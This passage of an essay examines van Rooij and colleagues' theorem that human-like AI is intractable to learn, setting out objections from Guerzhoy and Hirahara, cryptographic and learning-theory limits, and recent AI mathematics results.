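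One possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms, including encryption, by hand. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for this, and that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out both the steps and the secret key, nobody would expect a learner to predict the result. A simpler problem with this repair is that AI-by-Learning requires only a success rate slightly above chance over all situations, so a learner could fail whenever someone uses a cipher and still succeed overall.

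### What counts as human-like

Guerzhoy's second objection is that a proof about human-like behaviour needs a precise definition of it. The formal criterion doesn't supply one, and it would be far too easy to meet if applied to real people. Suppose behaviours are strings of 1,000 bits, enough for a reply of 125 characters. Almost all of the 2<sup>1000</sup> such strings are gibberish, so a random one has practically no chance of being suitable. If a person might reply "I don't know" in one situation out of a hundred, a program that always gives this reply beats chance by almost a percentage point, however large n is. It therefore meets the criterion without learning anything.

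On these assumptions, the claim that existing AI systems fail the theorem's standard is false. The standard is hard to meet only for distributions like those in Perfect-vs-Chance, where there are two possible answers and always giving the same one doesn't help. A stricter definition of "human-like" would exclude the program that always says "I don't know", but van Rooij and colleagues would then need a new proof that covers human data.

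Guerzhoy also argues that a proof about human behaviour would have to deal with inductive bias. Convolutional networks are easy to train on photographs because their structure suits natural images, and some other structure might suit human behaviour. The Ingenia theorem covers learners with every kind of bias, as Guerzhoy acknowledges, but only when each learner has to handle all the distributions. For any fixed distribution there is a fast learner that ignores the data and outputs a good program. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a good program exists. NP-hardness doesn't determine whether anyone can find it, because NP-hardness is a property of an infinite family of problems, not of a single one.

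### The limit on program size

Hirahara's theorem shows another gap between the formal problem and engineering. In the perfect case, the label is essentially a parity function of the input bits, so a fast learner can find the function by solving equations. Hirahara explains that the hard part is deciding whether a short program can compute that function.

A parity function of n inputs takes about n bits to write down, one for each input. If the size limit is a little above n, solving equations can distinguish Hirahara's two cases, because it gives a program within the limit that predicts fresh examples in the perfect case but can't in the chance case. These instances can therefore be hard only if the limit is lower, which means the whole program must be at most about as long as the description of a single situation. A 1,000-word description is about 50,000 bits long in ordinary text encoding,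 while Van Rooij and colleagues themselves mention networks with tens of millions of parameters. They also allow Dr. Ingenia to buy more memory, and about n extra bits would be enough on Hirahara's instances.

A generous size limit doesn't make a fast general learner possible, because the cryptographic hardness results apply to hypotheses of any form, but it does change the assumption the proof needs. Servedio notes that these results rely on average-case assumptions, which are stronger than P ≠ NP. Hirahara describes an obstacle to avoiding such assumptions. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed that nonadaptive reductions, in which all questions are fixed in advance, can't prove that learning with unrestricted hypotheses is NP-hard unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Most complexity theorists consider that collapse very unlikely.

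The theorem concerns time, so it also doesn't support the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that larger situations would require an astronomical number of examples. In Hirahara's setting, a number of examples proportional to the size limit is enough to determine the answer. By the counting bound for finite classes, a learner with unlimited time that looks for a perfect program of up to a million bits needs about 7 million examples for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. NP-hardness also doesn't establish how much time any particular n would require.

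### People, and learned systems in late 2026

Children learn to behave like the people around them within a few years. If cognition is a form of computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a program could in principle simulate a child, and Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including this one. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that children start with a brain shaped by evolution, which engineers don't know how to build. That may be so, but then the obstacle is that engineers lack a suitable inductive bias, and the theorem doesn't show that they can't find one.

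Guerzhoy extends the argument to evolution. If producing beings with human-level language were intractable for every physical process, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. This is a less convincing objection to the Ingenia theorem, because Dr. Ingenia has to match a particular mind, which could be harder than producing some kind of mind, as evolution did. The example of children avoids this difficulty because children do match a particular community.

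Learned systems can now do difficult intellectual work. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes AlphaProof, which learned to write computer-checked proofs. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a second system solved a fourth, giving a combined score at silver-medal level. By late 2026, AI systems were settling open research problems. Paul Erdős had conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this, and an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos then found a different disproof. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model succeeded in 48 percent of single attempts when it had the most computing time.

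These results show that the worst-case hardness of learning doesn't prevent learned systems from solving problems that experts had tried and failed to solve. They don't refute a claim about human likeness, since a system can find a proof in a way no human would.

If fast randomised programs can't solve all of NP, the reduction in the Ingenia theorem is therefore sound for the formal problem, in which the method must handle every distribution and every size limit. The step from that problem to human behaviour is unproven. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees, but this was true before the theorem. A prediction that engineers will succeed could also be correct without such a proof.

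### General claims that do hold

The most general impossibility claim needs no theory of computation. If two targets can produce the same data but require different answers, no learner, whether a function, a person or a machine, can be right about both when it sees those data. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because the chances of being right about the two targets add up to at most one. A bias doesn't help either, because favouring one target makes the learner less likely to be right about the other. But the claim implies only that information missing from the data has to come from somewhere else, such as a further question or prior knowledge.

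Another claim covers every function from random labelled examples to hypotheses. If every labelling of an infinite domain is a possible target, no number of examples fixed in advance guarantees a small error. This limit applies to people too. The claim no longer applies if the class of possible targets has finite VC dimension or, on a countable domain, if the number of examples may depend on the distribution.

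The strongest claim about programs is Putnam's, that each one fails to predict some computable sequence, and it needs no unproved assumption. But a sequence that defeats a predictor with a billion-bit description may itself take about a billion bits to describe, and there is no reason to think that anyone would want to predict it. A program slightly longer than the predictor could also predict that sequence.

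The strongest claim about fast programs is that none can learn every small circuit if one-way functions exist, even when the program chooses its own examples and only has to predict slightly better than chance. But the circuits in the proof contain secret keys, so the claim means little more than that a learner can't break good encryption. It leaves open how hard it is to learn a target that nobody designed to be unpredictable.
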